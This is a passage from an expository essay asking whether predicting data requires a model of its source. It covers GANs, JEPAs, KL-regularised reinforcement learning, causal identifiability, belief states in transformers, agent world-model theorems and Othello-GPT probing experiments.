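where the sum runs over all labels y′. But we can also treat exp(f(x)[y]) / Z as the joint probability P(x, y). Adding this up over the labels gives P(x), and dividing the joint probability by P(x) returns the classifier's usual output. Grathwohl and colleagues concluded that there is "a generative model hidden within every standard discriminative model".

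The conclusion is correct as algebra, but ordinary training does not determine the hidden model. Suppose a spam filter gives an email logits of 2 for "spam" and 0 for "not spam". Its probability of spam is e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88. Logits of 5 and 3 would give the same probability of spam, but the email's unnormalised probability would be e³, or about 20, times higher. Training on labels depends only on the difference between the logits, so the same amount can be added to both logits of any email without changing how well the filter fits the labels. As with the two mailboxes, the same P(y|x) fits many versions of P(x).

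The shift may still carry information as a by-product. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) calculates the same energy from a language model's next-token logits and treats low energy as a sign of confidence. On the puzzle game Sokoban, the average energy of the tokens that specified moves correlated at 0.54 with how much rewards varied between attempts, while the energy of the reasoning tokens showed no clear correlation. But energy can differ even when confidence is the same, as with the two pairs of logits in the spam example.

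Grathwohl and colleagues added a second training objective to constrain the density. They generated pictures by starting from noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to lower the energy, with some randomness. They then adjusted the weights to lower the energy of real pictures and raise that of generated ones, while also training the network to classify in the usual way. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the network reached 92.9 per cent accuracy, against 95.8 per cent for a standard classifier. Most of the gap came from leaving out a normalisation step. The network fell between two dedicated image generators on one measure of picture quality and was clearly worse than both on another. Its output had the same form as before, so whether it modelled pictures or only labels depended on how they trained it.

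Even an exact density can be a poor guide to what a model has learned. Grathwohl and colleagues tested Glow, a generative model that calculates the exact probability density of a picture. After training on CIFAR-10, it gave photographs of house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 pictures in about 95 per cent of comparisons.

### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, produces samples but provides no likelihood. It has two networks: a generator, which turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and a discriminator, which receives a mixture of real and generated pictures and estimates the probability that each is real. Training improves the discriminator's estimates and changes the generator so that the discriminator accepts more of its pictures as real.

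*Learning in Implicit Generative Models* (Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan, 2016) calls a model "implicit" if it specifies only a procedure for producing data, and "prescribed" if it specifies a likelihood. The generator still defines a distribution over pictures, but to find the probability of a region, we would have to find all the random inputs that lead there, which we can't do for a deep network.

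The discriminator makes training possible without this calculation. If p(x) is the density of real pictures and q(x) that of generated ones, and the mixture contains equal numbers of each, the best possible discriminator outputs

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

An output of 0.8 means that the picture is four times as probable among real pictures as among generated ones, so the generator should produce more like it. A GAN learns to generate with the help of a classifier. If training succeeds completely, the distributions of real and generated pictures, p and q, are equal, and the discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything. As Dai and Du observe, this leaves only the sampler, because the discriminator no longer carries any information about the density.

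Training often stops short of that. The objective doesn't directly reward variety, so the generator may produce only a few kinds of picture that the discriminator classifies as real, a failure called mode collapse. A generator trained on cats and dogs could produce convincing pictures of cats and none of dogs, which would make it a bad model of the data.

The random numbers fed to a GAN's generator are latent variables, but nothing in training requires them to correspond to causes in the world. Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan point out that simulators in climate science and population genetics are also implicit models. Those simulators encode causes because scientists built them from what they know of the mechanisms. A GAN's generator has the same mathematical form, but its function is learned in training, so we can't infer from the form alone that it encodes causes too.

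### Joint-embedding predictive architectures

Yann LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, as a way to learn a world model without generating data. Given part of a video, a JEPA predicts an abstract description of what comes next rather than its pixels. As *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) describes it, an encoder f turns the context x and the target y into lists of numbers, z_x = f(x) and z_y = f(y). A predictor g then estimates z_y from z_x, perhaps with extra information c such as a robot's action. Training reduces the distance between g(z_x, c) and z_y.

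The encoder can leave out whatever is unpredictable. In a video of a car passing a tree, it could keep the car's position and drop the movement of each leaf, whereas a model that has to predict the pixels must use some of its weights for the leaves. But an encoder could also give every video the same numbers, which would make predictions perfectly accurate but useless, so JEPAs need some additional mechanism to prevent this collapse.

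A JEPA is not generative by the statistical definition. *VJEPA* (2026) notes that the standard JEPA objective neither reconstructs observations nor assigns a likelihood to pixels. A standard JEPA also doesn't give a distribution over the features it predicts. If a ball on a ridge may roll left or right, the usual squared error pushes the prediction towards the average of the two outcomes, and *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) notes that this average may not correspond to any possible outcome. Some versions add a latent variable that selects among possible futures, and the variational version in *VJEPA* models the uncertainty explicitly.

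JEPAs learn something about how data are distributed. In *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that the JEPA training objective is equivalent to compressing a table of which observations occur together, given an action. *Beyond Generative Priors* (2026) describes a score calculated from how much a trained encoder's output changes when a picture is altered very slightly. The score tends to be higher for pictures from denser regions of the data.

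The case for calling a JEPA a world model rests on what people can do with it. Meta's V-JEPA 2 learned from video and then from a modest amount of robot data. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) reports that the model can support robot object-handling tasks it was not trained on, by searching for a sequence of actions whose predicted features fit the goal. The search makes this method slow. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, cites a probing study in which prediction, not reconstruction, made a video model's activations informative about actions.

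Researchers disagree about whether a world model must be generative. Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critiques of World Models*, define a world model as a generative model that simulates possible next states of the world, and they want its training loss tied to actual observations. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, present JEPA as an alternative to "purely generative approaches". Part of this disagreement is about terminology, because Xing and colleagues' formula gives the probability of the next state given the current state and an action, and a probabilistic JEPA could give such a probability for its own features. The substantive disagreement is about whether features will omit something important if they never have to account for the observations.

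### What reinforcement learning changes

After pretraining, in which language models learn to predict text, developers usually train them further. In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm gives each of the model's outputs a numerical reward and adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward outputs more probable. The reward may come from a second model trained to predict which of two replies people prefer, or from a check such as whether a program runs.

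Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show what happens if training maximises expected reward and nothing else. The best strategy is to put all probability on the highest-scoring output, even if the reward is flawless. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution has moved from the pretrained one. With the penalty, the best distribution is

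P_new(x) = P_old(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where r(x) is the reward, β sets the strength of the penalty and Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. The table applies the formula to three possible replies.

| Reply | Pretrained probability | Reward | New probability, β = 1 | New probability, β = 0.5 | Reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0 |
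| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 1 |

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior and the reward in place of evidence. Korbak and colleagues conclude that a model trained this way is better understood as a generative model than as a rule for choosing actions. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for whole sequences of an agent's steps. But the result describes the optimum, which real training only approaches. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also reports that in practice an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early.

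Even at the optimum, the distribution produced by reward training is no longer an estimate of how text occurs in the world. If 30 per cent of the answers to some question on the web are wrong, a well-pretrained model gives wrong answers about 30 per cent of the probability in that context. Rewarding correct answers lowers that figure, so the model answers the question more accurately but predicts web text less accurately. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained on human feedback predicted arbitrary documents worse than the pretrained models they came from. The paper suggests that the trained models plan long replies around certain recurring phrases, and so give too little probability to documents that lack them.

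After this training, the model still assigns a probability to every text and can produce samples. The probabilities now describe what the model will write. Whether the training also gives the model goals is a separate question.

### Comparing the systems

| System | Probabilities for the data | Training objective | Latent variables | Produces samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | Yes | Fit inputs and labels | The label, if missing | Yes |
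| Pretrained language model | Yes | Predict the next token | No | Yes |
| Language model after reinforcement learning | For its own outputs | Earn reward | No | Yes |
| Ordinary classifier | Not determined by training | Predict labels | No | No |
| Classifier with added energy training | Yes, except for the constant Z | Predict labels and fit inputs | No | Yes, slowly |
| GAN | Implicit only | Fool a classifier | Random numbers | Yes |
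| JEPA | No | Predict features | In some versions | No |

Anyone who argues that a system represents the world because it is generative has to specify which property they mean. The ability to produce samples is weak support, because a GAN can generate perfect images of cats while failing to cover half its training data. Assigning probabilities is no better, because the table of email counts does that too. Latent variables can't support the argument for language models, the systems it most often concerns, because they have none in the relevant sense.

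The training objective is the most promising basis and the one Sutskever's argument uses, because training a model to predict every token penalises it for anything about the text that it fails to anticipate. But the penalty comes from prediction, and a JEPA is trained with a version of it even though it generates no data. The first premise is therefore more plausible as a claim that predicting sufficiently rich data well requires encoding what produces the data. For a chatbot, that claim applies directly only to pretraining, and someone would have to show separately that reinforcement learning preserves or adds to what the model encoded.

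The premise's contrast with sorting also becomes weaker, because next-token prediction is itself a form of sorting, with tens of thousands of labels and almost any text as input. If it forces a network to encode more than a bird classifier does, that is probably because choosing the right label requires more information.

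## Whether predicting data requires a model of what produced it

Different mechanisms can produce exactly the same data, which is a problem for the first premise. A model that fits such data perfectly might contain any of these mechanisms, or none of them. But predicting some data optimally requires tracking hidden states, and researchers have proved that agents competent at enough different tasks must have learned how their environment works. These results are compatible because accurate prediction can require a model to capture some facts about a source but not others.

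### Two causal explanations of one table

Suppose a villager notes every day whether the shop is open (X = 1) and whether the street is busy (Y = 1). The shop opens on half of all days, so P(X=1) = 0.5, and Y equals X with probability 0.8.

| | Street busy (Y = 1) | Street quiet (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Shop open (X = 1) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Shop closed (X = 0) | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The open shop may draw people into the street, in which case X causes Y, or the shopkeeper may open up on seeing a crowd, in which case Y causes X. A program based on the first explanation would choose X and then make Y match it with probability 0.8, while a program based on the second would choose Y first and then X. Both programs generate the four combinations in the proportions of the table, so we couldn't tell from the records which explanation is right, however many days they covered.

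The two explanations give different predictions for interventions. An intervention, written do(X=1), sets a variable from outside and overrides its usual causes. If the council orders the shop to open every day, P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is 0.8 under the first explanation but 0.5 under the second, because there the order has no effect on the crowd. The ordinary conditional probability P(Y=1 | X=1) is 0.8 under both, so a discriminative model that predicts Y from X, like a generative model, does not determine the causal direction.

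This example illustrates the causal hierarchy theorem. Richens and Everitt (2024) explain in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that, by this theorem, observations alone are almost always insufficient to identify every causal relation. They add that extra assumptions about the mechanism, or data from changed conditions, can reveal the direction of causation. For example, if a new bus stop brings more people into the street and the shop then opens more often, the crowd must influence the shopkeeper.

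Experiments on one variable do not always determine what an intervention on another would do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* constructs two causal models that a medical AI might have learned. Both give the same effects of two treatments on a patient's blood pressure and chance of a good outcome, but they differ for patients whose blood pressure is held at a fixed level by another drug. The formulas imply that, in one model, these patients have a 20 per cent chance of a good outcome with the first treatment and an 80 per cent chance with the second. In the other model, the chances are 80 and 40 per cent. Two AIs using these models would therefore make opposite decisions for such patients, although both models fit the same data on past patients.

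### Rotating the latent variables

Latent variables have a similar problem. Many image generators start from independent random numbers with a bell-shaped, or Gaussian, distribution. Suppose a generator of faces uses two of them, z₁ for the person's age and z₂ for how broadly they smile. We can define two new variables by rotating the old ones through 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

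The new variables are also independent and Gaussian, with the same variance, because the joint density of z₁ and z₂ depends only on the distance from the origin, which a rotation doesn't change. A second generator could take u₁ and u₂, undo the rotation, and draw the same faces with the same frequencies. But neither of its latent variables would stand for age or for smiling, since each is a mixture of the two. A rotation by any other angle would fit the faces equally well, so a perfect fit can't show which latent variables a generator uses.

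Some known conditions remove this ambiguity. If the data are linear mixtures of independent latent variables, with at least as many mixtures as variables, and at most one of the variables is Gaussian, the data determine the variables up to their order, sign and scale. The proof works because rotating independent non-Gaussian variables generally makes them dependent. If the generator can be any smooth nonlinear function, independence is no longer enough, whatever the distributions. It can help to observe something else as well, such as a label or time stamp, if each latent variable's distribution changes with it in enough different ways. Under some further conditions, the data then determine each variable up to order and a rescaling. All these results assume that the true generator belongs to the class of models under study, which nobody can check from the data alone.

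### Belief states

The case for the premise starts with processes whose hidden state changes over time. One example is a machine with two coins, one fair and one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time. The machine is equally likely to start with either coin, and after every toss it switches coins with probability 0.1. An observer sees the result of each toss but not which coin was used.

After one head, Bayes' rule gives the biased coin a probability of 0.45/(0.45 + 0.25) = 0.643. The machine may then switch coins, which reduces this to 0.643 × 0.9 + 0.357 × 0.1 = 0.614. The probability of another head is therefore 0.614 × 0.9 + 0.386 × 0.5 = 0.746.

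The two probabilities 0.614 and 0.386 are the observer's belief state. The process is a hidden Markov model, meaning that each output and the next hidden state depend only on the current hidden state. For any such process, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the rule for updating the belief state η after an output x:

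η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities of producing x and moving from one hidden state to another, and multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the results. For heads, the table's entries are 0.81 for staying with the biased coin, 0.09 for going from biased to fair, 0.05 for going from fair to biased, and 0.45 for staying with the fair coin. A single update multiplies (0.5, 0.5) by the table to get (0.43, 0.27), then divides by the sum, 0.70, to get (0.614, 0.386).

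The order of the tosses matters, so counting heads cannot replace this calculation. After a head and then a tail, the probability of a head on the third toss is 0.617. After a tail and then a head, it is 0.653, because the machine has had more time to switch since the earlier toss. A predictor that stored only the number of heads would give the same probability in both cases, so it would be wrong in at least one.

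The observer also has more to keep track of than the machine. The machine is always in one of two states, while the observer's probability can take an unlimited number of values as the tosses continue. Shai and colleagues stress this difference between generating and predicting. A predictor must know how the process works and also work out from the data which state the process is in.

### Belief states in transformers

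A recurrent network carries information forward only through its current state. Earlier theory implies that the network can predict optimally only if this state contains all the past information relevant to the future. It is less clear that a transformer needs such a state, because it can look back at every earlier token in its context. Shai and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on the outputs of hidden Markov models and looked for belief states in the activations.

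Their first process, Mess3, has three hidden states and produces three letters. A belief state is therefore three probabilities that add up to 1, which we can plot as a point in a triangle. The points that an optimal observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to map the 64 activations in the final layer to the correct belief states, and the result closely resembled the fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training. When they paired activations with belief states at random, the regression sent every point to the middle of the triangle, so the fitting method alone did not produce the fractal.

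In Mess3, however, the belief state can be calculated from the correct probabilities for the next letter, so a network that represented only its next prediction would have produced the same fractal. The same is true of the coins, where the probability of heads is 0.5 plus 0.4 times the probability that the coin is the biased one. The second process can distinguish a network that represents the belief state from one that represents only its next prediction. It repeatedly produces two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but a predictor that discards the first bit can't predict the third.

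For this process, Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the belief states that they read from the transformer, and compared them with the distances between the true belief states and between the next-token probabilities. The distances between true belief states matched with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit, while those between next-token probabilities matched with an R² of only 0.31. The transformer had kept information that helps predict later tokens but not the next one. The whole pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activations from all layers. They used processes with three to five hidden states and did not test whether the network uses the belief states to calculate its predictions.

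Later work extended the finding to other networks and processes. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports the same geometry in recurrent networks and transformers. It interprets attention, which combines information from different tokens in a transformer, as building up the belief state. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) studies how transformers represent interacting agents.

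Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, studied six open language models with billions of weights instead of toy networks. They gave each model a prompt of 20,000 letters generated by one of 40 hidden Markov processes, without training it on any of them. They designed 30 of the processes themselves, so that these were unlikely to appear in the models' training data. Predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. From that point, linear probes could recover the correct belief states from the activations, with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the model and process.

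Balcells and colleagues also tested whether the models use this information by overwriting the part of the activations that the probe had identified. Predictions remained about as good as before when the new values were for the correct belief state, but became much worse when they were for an unrelated one. This is better evidence than a probe alone, though they had selected processes that the models predicted well, and the smallest model gave weaker results. On typical processes, one of the best models predicted about as accurately as a formula that uses only the last three to five letters, so some of the information in the activations evidently does not reach the output.

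Whether a network that tracks a belief state thereby has a belief is a separate question.

### Agents that must have learned a causal model

The belief-state results concern passive prediction, whereas Richens and Everitt derive a causal model from an agent's success at making decisions, including which label to give an input. They assume that the agent knows what has changed in its environment and decides well after every intervention in a large set, and after random mixtures of them. They also assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, and that the best decision depends on how the environment behaves. Under these conditions, for almost all decision tasks, the agent's choices are enough to work out the causal relations and probabilities of everything that influences its score. If its choices are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model is only approximate and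 may omit weak causal links.

The proof uses the points at which the best decision changes. Suppose an agent bets on whether the village street is busy. With probability q the council orders the shop to open, and otherwise it closes the street to everyone. If the shop draws the crowd, the street is busy with probability 0.8q, so the best bet changes from "quiet" to "busy" when q passes 0.625. If the crowd influences the shopkeeper, the probability is 0.5q, and "quiet" is the best bet for every q below 1. We could tell which explanation the agent's decisions reflect by asking for its bet at several values of q.

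Good performance on the training distribution is a much weaker condition than this assumption. If we can learn only the joint distribution of X and Y from the training data, we can't determine the causal direction, so no training method can guarantee an agent that adapts to every intervention on X and Y. The image classifiers that failed on landbirds over water did not meet the assumption. Richens and Everitt's theorem therefore supports the claim that sufficiently robust systems have learned causal models, but it doesn't identify which trained systems are robust.

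Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replaced changes in the environment with variety in the agent's goals. Their environment has a finite number of states, which the agent can observe completely. It can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states stay the same over time. The agent receives goals made up of as many as n steps, and for each goal its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

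|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition with P = 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 if n is 101 and 0.0075 if n is 10,001.

The method again relies on choices between alternatives. Suppose a robot's attempts to open a door succeed 70 per cent of the time. Before it makes 100 attempts, we let it choose whether to aim for at most k successes or more than k. A competent robot will choose "more than k" when k is 50 and "at most k" when k is 90. Its choice will change at some value of k near 70, which gives us an estimate of its success rate on that door.

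An agent whose goals all concern the very next step needs no such model. It needs to know at most which action is best, not how likely that action is to work, and Richens and colleagues prove that one cannot infer any bounds on the transition probabilities from its choices. Pursuing a single goal also requires only limited knowledge, even over many steps. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) finds that an optimal policy for one reward carries n log m bits of information about an environment, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions. For 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, while a full table of the environment's transition probabilities can have 1,900 independent entries.

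Richens and colleagues tested their method in an environment of that size. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the estimated probabilities were still accurate on average and became more accurate as the agents mastered longer goals. This makes the result more relevant to real systems, which are never competent at everything. They caution that the theorem shows only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the agent has an internal representation in the strict sense.

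The recovered model also leaves out some causal facts. An agent can be optimal for every goal if it knows the transition probabilities, meaning how likely each next state is given the current state and action. Richens and colleagues point out that when the state of the village consists of two variables, X and Y, almost all transition probabilities fit both "X causes Y" and "Y causes X" within a single time step. An agent would need to know which is correct to adapt to interventions on X and Y.

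### Which distinctions prediction requires

A second machine with a different biased coin can produce every sequence of heads and tails with exactly the same probability as the first. Its biased coin lands heads 86 per cent of the time, and the machine starts with this coin with probability 5/9. It switches to the fair coin after about 5 per cent of the biased coin's heads and 32 per cent of its tails, and switches back with probability 1/9 after each toss of the fair coin. After one head and the possible switch, an observer of the first machine gives a probability of 0.614 that its biased coin is in use, while an observer of the second gives 0.683. Both predict another head with probability 0.746.

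An optimal predictor of these tosses must track a quantity that varies with the history in the right way, but the tosses don't determine whether that quantity is the probability of a 90 per cent coin or of an 86 per cent coin. A linear probe couldn't settle this either, because the second machine's number is always the first machine's number divided by 0.9, so a probe that can read one can read the other equally well. This ambiguity arises because the probability of any future sequence is a linear function of the belief state, as *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) shows, so we can rescale the belief state and adjust the mechanism to compensate. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same process. The process does, however, determine the probabilities of all possible futures.

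A network may even track states of a different kind from those that produced its data. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports that networks can represent belief states over compact models that use the mathematics of quantum theory, even when an ordinary process generated the data. Some researchers in reinforcement learning avoid the ambiguity by defining a state by what it predicts, without postulating a latent variable behind the observations. *Beliefs in feedback* traces this tradition.

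The required distinctions also depend on the questions a system has to answer. Since neither coin favours tails, an agent that only bets on the next toss should always choose heads, which it can do without remembering anything. To assign accurate probabilities, it would need the belief state. Nayebi (2026) proves general versions of both points in *What Capable Agents Must Know*. An agent that does well on average must distinguish two histories if they call for opposite bets at clearly favourable odds and its tasks include enough such bets. But two environments can call for the same bet in every situation and still differ in their probabilities. Those probabilities can be recovered from the agent's choices if it also has to choose between the bet and lotteries with known chances of winning. After one head, for instance, it should prefer a bet on heads to a lottery that wins 70 per cent of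 the time, but not to one that wins 80 per cent.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem of Richens and colleagues to agents that act partly at random and can't observe everything. A model of the hidden world can still be recovered from such an agent, but only because the agent's goals refer to hidden states. If the goals refer only to observations, an agent can be optimal without knowing the hidden world. In the extreme case where every state looks the same, the agent can't learn anything about the states.

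In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) considers a language model's encoding that may merge different states of the world, and splits the lowest loss it allows into two parts. The first is the uncertainty that would remain even if the model knew the state of the world. The second is the extra loss from merging states, which is zero if and only if the merged states give the same next-token probabilities in practically all training contexts.

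Suppose two equally likely states differ only in one kind of context, where the next word is certainly "yes" in one state and certainly "no" in the other. A model that merges the states incurs one extra bit of loss each time this context occurs. If the context makes up 1 per cent of the training contexts, merging raises the average loss by 0.01 bits per token, so an optimal model must keep the states apart. If the context never occurs in training, merging does not raise the training loss. The merged model would then fail if users gave it that context, and no prompt could make it distinguish states that its weights treat identically in every context. Dalla Riva also predicts that pressure towards simpler encodings will first remove the distinctions that reduce the loss least.

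Dalla Riva checked the equation on translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and the *Communist Manifesto*, treating the language of a text as the hidden state. As the set of prediction tasks grew, the number of groups of languages that the data could distinguish rose from one to five, and the extra loss from merging languages matched the theory. This confirms the calculation in a small case, but real training may not reach an optimal encoding.

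The same reasoning applies to conditional predictors, because Dalla Riva's loss is for predicting the next token given a context. The distribution of contexts matters only because it determines how often training tests each distinction. The result therefore covers a spam filter, with the email as the context and its label as the token. The filter has to distinguish two kinds of sender only if doing so changes the probability of the label for some emails. A model of the emails themselves must also distinguish senders who differ only in writing style, since style changes which words come next.

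The first premise is therefore true only of differences in the source that affect the predictions in question, provided that the system predicts nearly optimally. However well a model fits the villager's table, it can't learn from the table whether the shop draws the crowd. It might learn this from a text reporting that the council once ordered the shop to open and the street stayed quiet. Unlike predicting the table, predicting such reports could require a model to distinguish the two explanations.

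## What researchers have found inside trained models

A near-optimal predictor must track the differences in its data source that affect its predictions, but no theorem guarantees that training will produce such a predictor. Researchers therefore test trained networks by probing and altering their activations. Most of these experiments use networks that generate text, game moves or pictures. Networks trained only to classify data should encode less by the same reasoning, so we need the same experiments on them for comparison.

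### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must enclose at least one line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the enclosed discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore determines the whole board, but a disc's colour can depend on many moves made after it was placed.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its only input was the sequence of moves, with each move given as a token for one of the 60 squares where players can put a disc (the four central squares are full from the start). The training data did not include the layout of the board, the colours of the discs or the rules. The trained network's most probable next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time,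 against 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. To check that it had not just memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47 per cent of the time. Linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, were wrong on at least 20.4 per cent of squares, not much better than the roughly 27 per cent on an untrained network. When the probe was a small neural network, the error fell to 1.7 per cent in the seventh of eight layers, compared with 26.2 per cent on the untrained network. The comparison with the untrained network matters because a powerful probe might work out the board by itself from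 any network whose activations preserve the list of moves.

To test whether Othello-GPT uses this information, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe's prediction for one disc switched colour, while leaving the list of moves alone. They repeated the change in successive layers, because later layers otherwise partly restored the original board. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting missed legal moves and predicted illegal moves as errors. The average number of errors per position was 2.68 without the edit and 0.12 with it. For altered boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These boards never occurred in training, so Othello-GPT can't have memorised the legal moves for them.

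### A simpler way to read the board

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had failed because they were trained on the wrong categories. Othello-GPT primarily encodes discs as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. With these categories, a linear probe classified up to 99.6 per cent of squares correctly, compared with about 75 per cent for black and white.

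The choice of categories matters so much because a linear probe cannot work out whether a disc is black or white from separate encodings of whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let m be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black if m × t = 1 and white if m × t = −1. If the network encodes m and t separately, a linear probe can only calculate a sum of the form am + bt + c. This sum would have to be positive for both black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and negative for both white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). But the sums for the two black cases add up to 2c, and so do the sums for the two white cases, so 2c would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible.

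The linear reading also made editing easier. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding one list of numbers to the activations at each layer, which reduced average errors from 2.72 to 0.10. They could also erase a disc, with an average of 0.02 errors.

A probe has to beat predictions made from simple features of the input, as well as a probe of an untrained network. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls the accuracy of those predictions the floor. For Othello, Garg's richest set of features recorded who had placed each disc and how long ago, but ignored all changes of colour. A classifier using these features got 80 per cent of squares right for black and white. The linear probe got only about 74 per cent, so its score is no evidence that the network keeps track of the board. For "mine" and "yours", the floor was 81 per cent and the linear probe reached 98.6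 per cent, which is 92 per cent of the possible improvement over the floor. Othello-GPT must therefore have computed most of the colour changes.

Later studies found similar results in other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, and all of them learned similar features of the board. A test that matched these features to the board's layout without supervision reached up to 99 per cent accuracy. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on mixtures of games with different rules, and linear probes could read the board in each variant.

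### One board or many local rules

These experiments do not show how Othello-GPT works out the board. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, found that it uses many independent rules, each about a small part of the board, rather than updating the whole board after each move as a simple program would. One rule shifts the network's reading of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours" if the last move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. This is wrong when B4 or C4 is "mine", and later layers then have to correct it.

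Lin and colleagues also studied how the network works out legal moves from the board. They counted 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, and found neurons in three layers that identified 75.2 per cent of these patterns almost perfectly. Their best guess was that the network has learned only a collection of such rules, but they could not rule out that it also contains a single compact algorithm.

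Commenters on the post questioned whether local rules count against a board representation. Updating the board move by move can take 60 sequential steps, and Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it has to do much of the work in parallel. One commenter pointed out that even an ordinary program for finding legal moves runs a long series of local checks. The editing experiments support this reply. If changing one disc in the activations correctly changes the predicted moves, the network has something that works like a board, even if it builds that board from hundreds of imperfect rules.

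The network's representation of the board only partly explains its predictions. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the network often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. Few squares are empty by then and most of them are legal moves, so simpler cues may be enough to predict them. Editing the represented board still changed the predictions at this stage, with 0.112 errors on average, which suggests that several mechanisms operate at once.

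Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tested how well local rules explain the model's neurons. Short decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions about the board, predicted the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer fairly well. They then switched off the neurons for one pattern. For squares outside the middle of the board, the probability of a move fell below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7 per cent of cases where that pattern made the move legal, but in only 0.76 per cent of cases where a different pattern did. The neurons therefore do what the trees describe, but in most positions something else keeps the move's probability from falling that far.

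The network also encodes some information about how the board changes. The rule about A4 updates the board after a move, and Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes could read which discs the latest move had turned over. When they removed this information for one disc, the network's predictions better matched a board on which that disc had kept its old colour, with average errors falling from 1.686 to 0.486. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reported that linear probes can also distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and tell apart three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, enclosing no discs, and making a move that only the opponent could make. Cao and colleagues did not alter the activations, so their experiment doesn't show whether the network uses this information.

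### Places, dates and truth in language models

Othello-GPT is a small network with a very regular world. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a comparable map in Llama-2, a language model that Meta trained on ordinary text. They gave the model news headlines and the names of places, people and works, and trained linear probes to predict each place's coordinates or each other item's date from the activations at the end of the input.

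The name itself may contain part of the answer, as "Iowa's Dallas County" contains the state. To measure how much, Garg trained predictors on short sequences of letters from the same names, without a language model. The table compares these predictors' R² scores with those of the published probes for two sizes of Llama-2.

| Names | Spelling alone | 7 billion weights | 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
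| Places in the world | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the US | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
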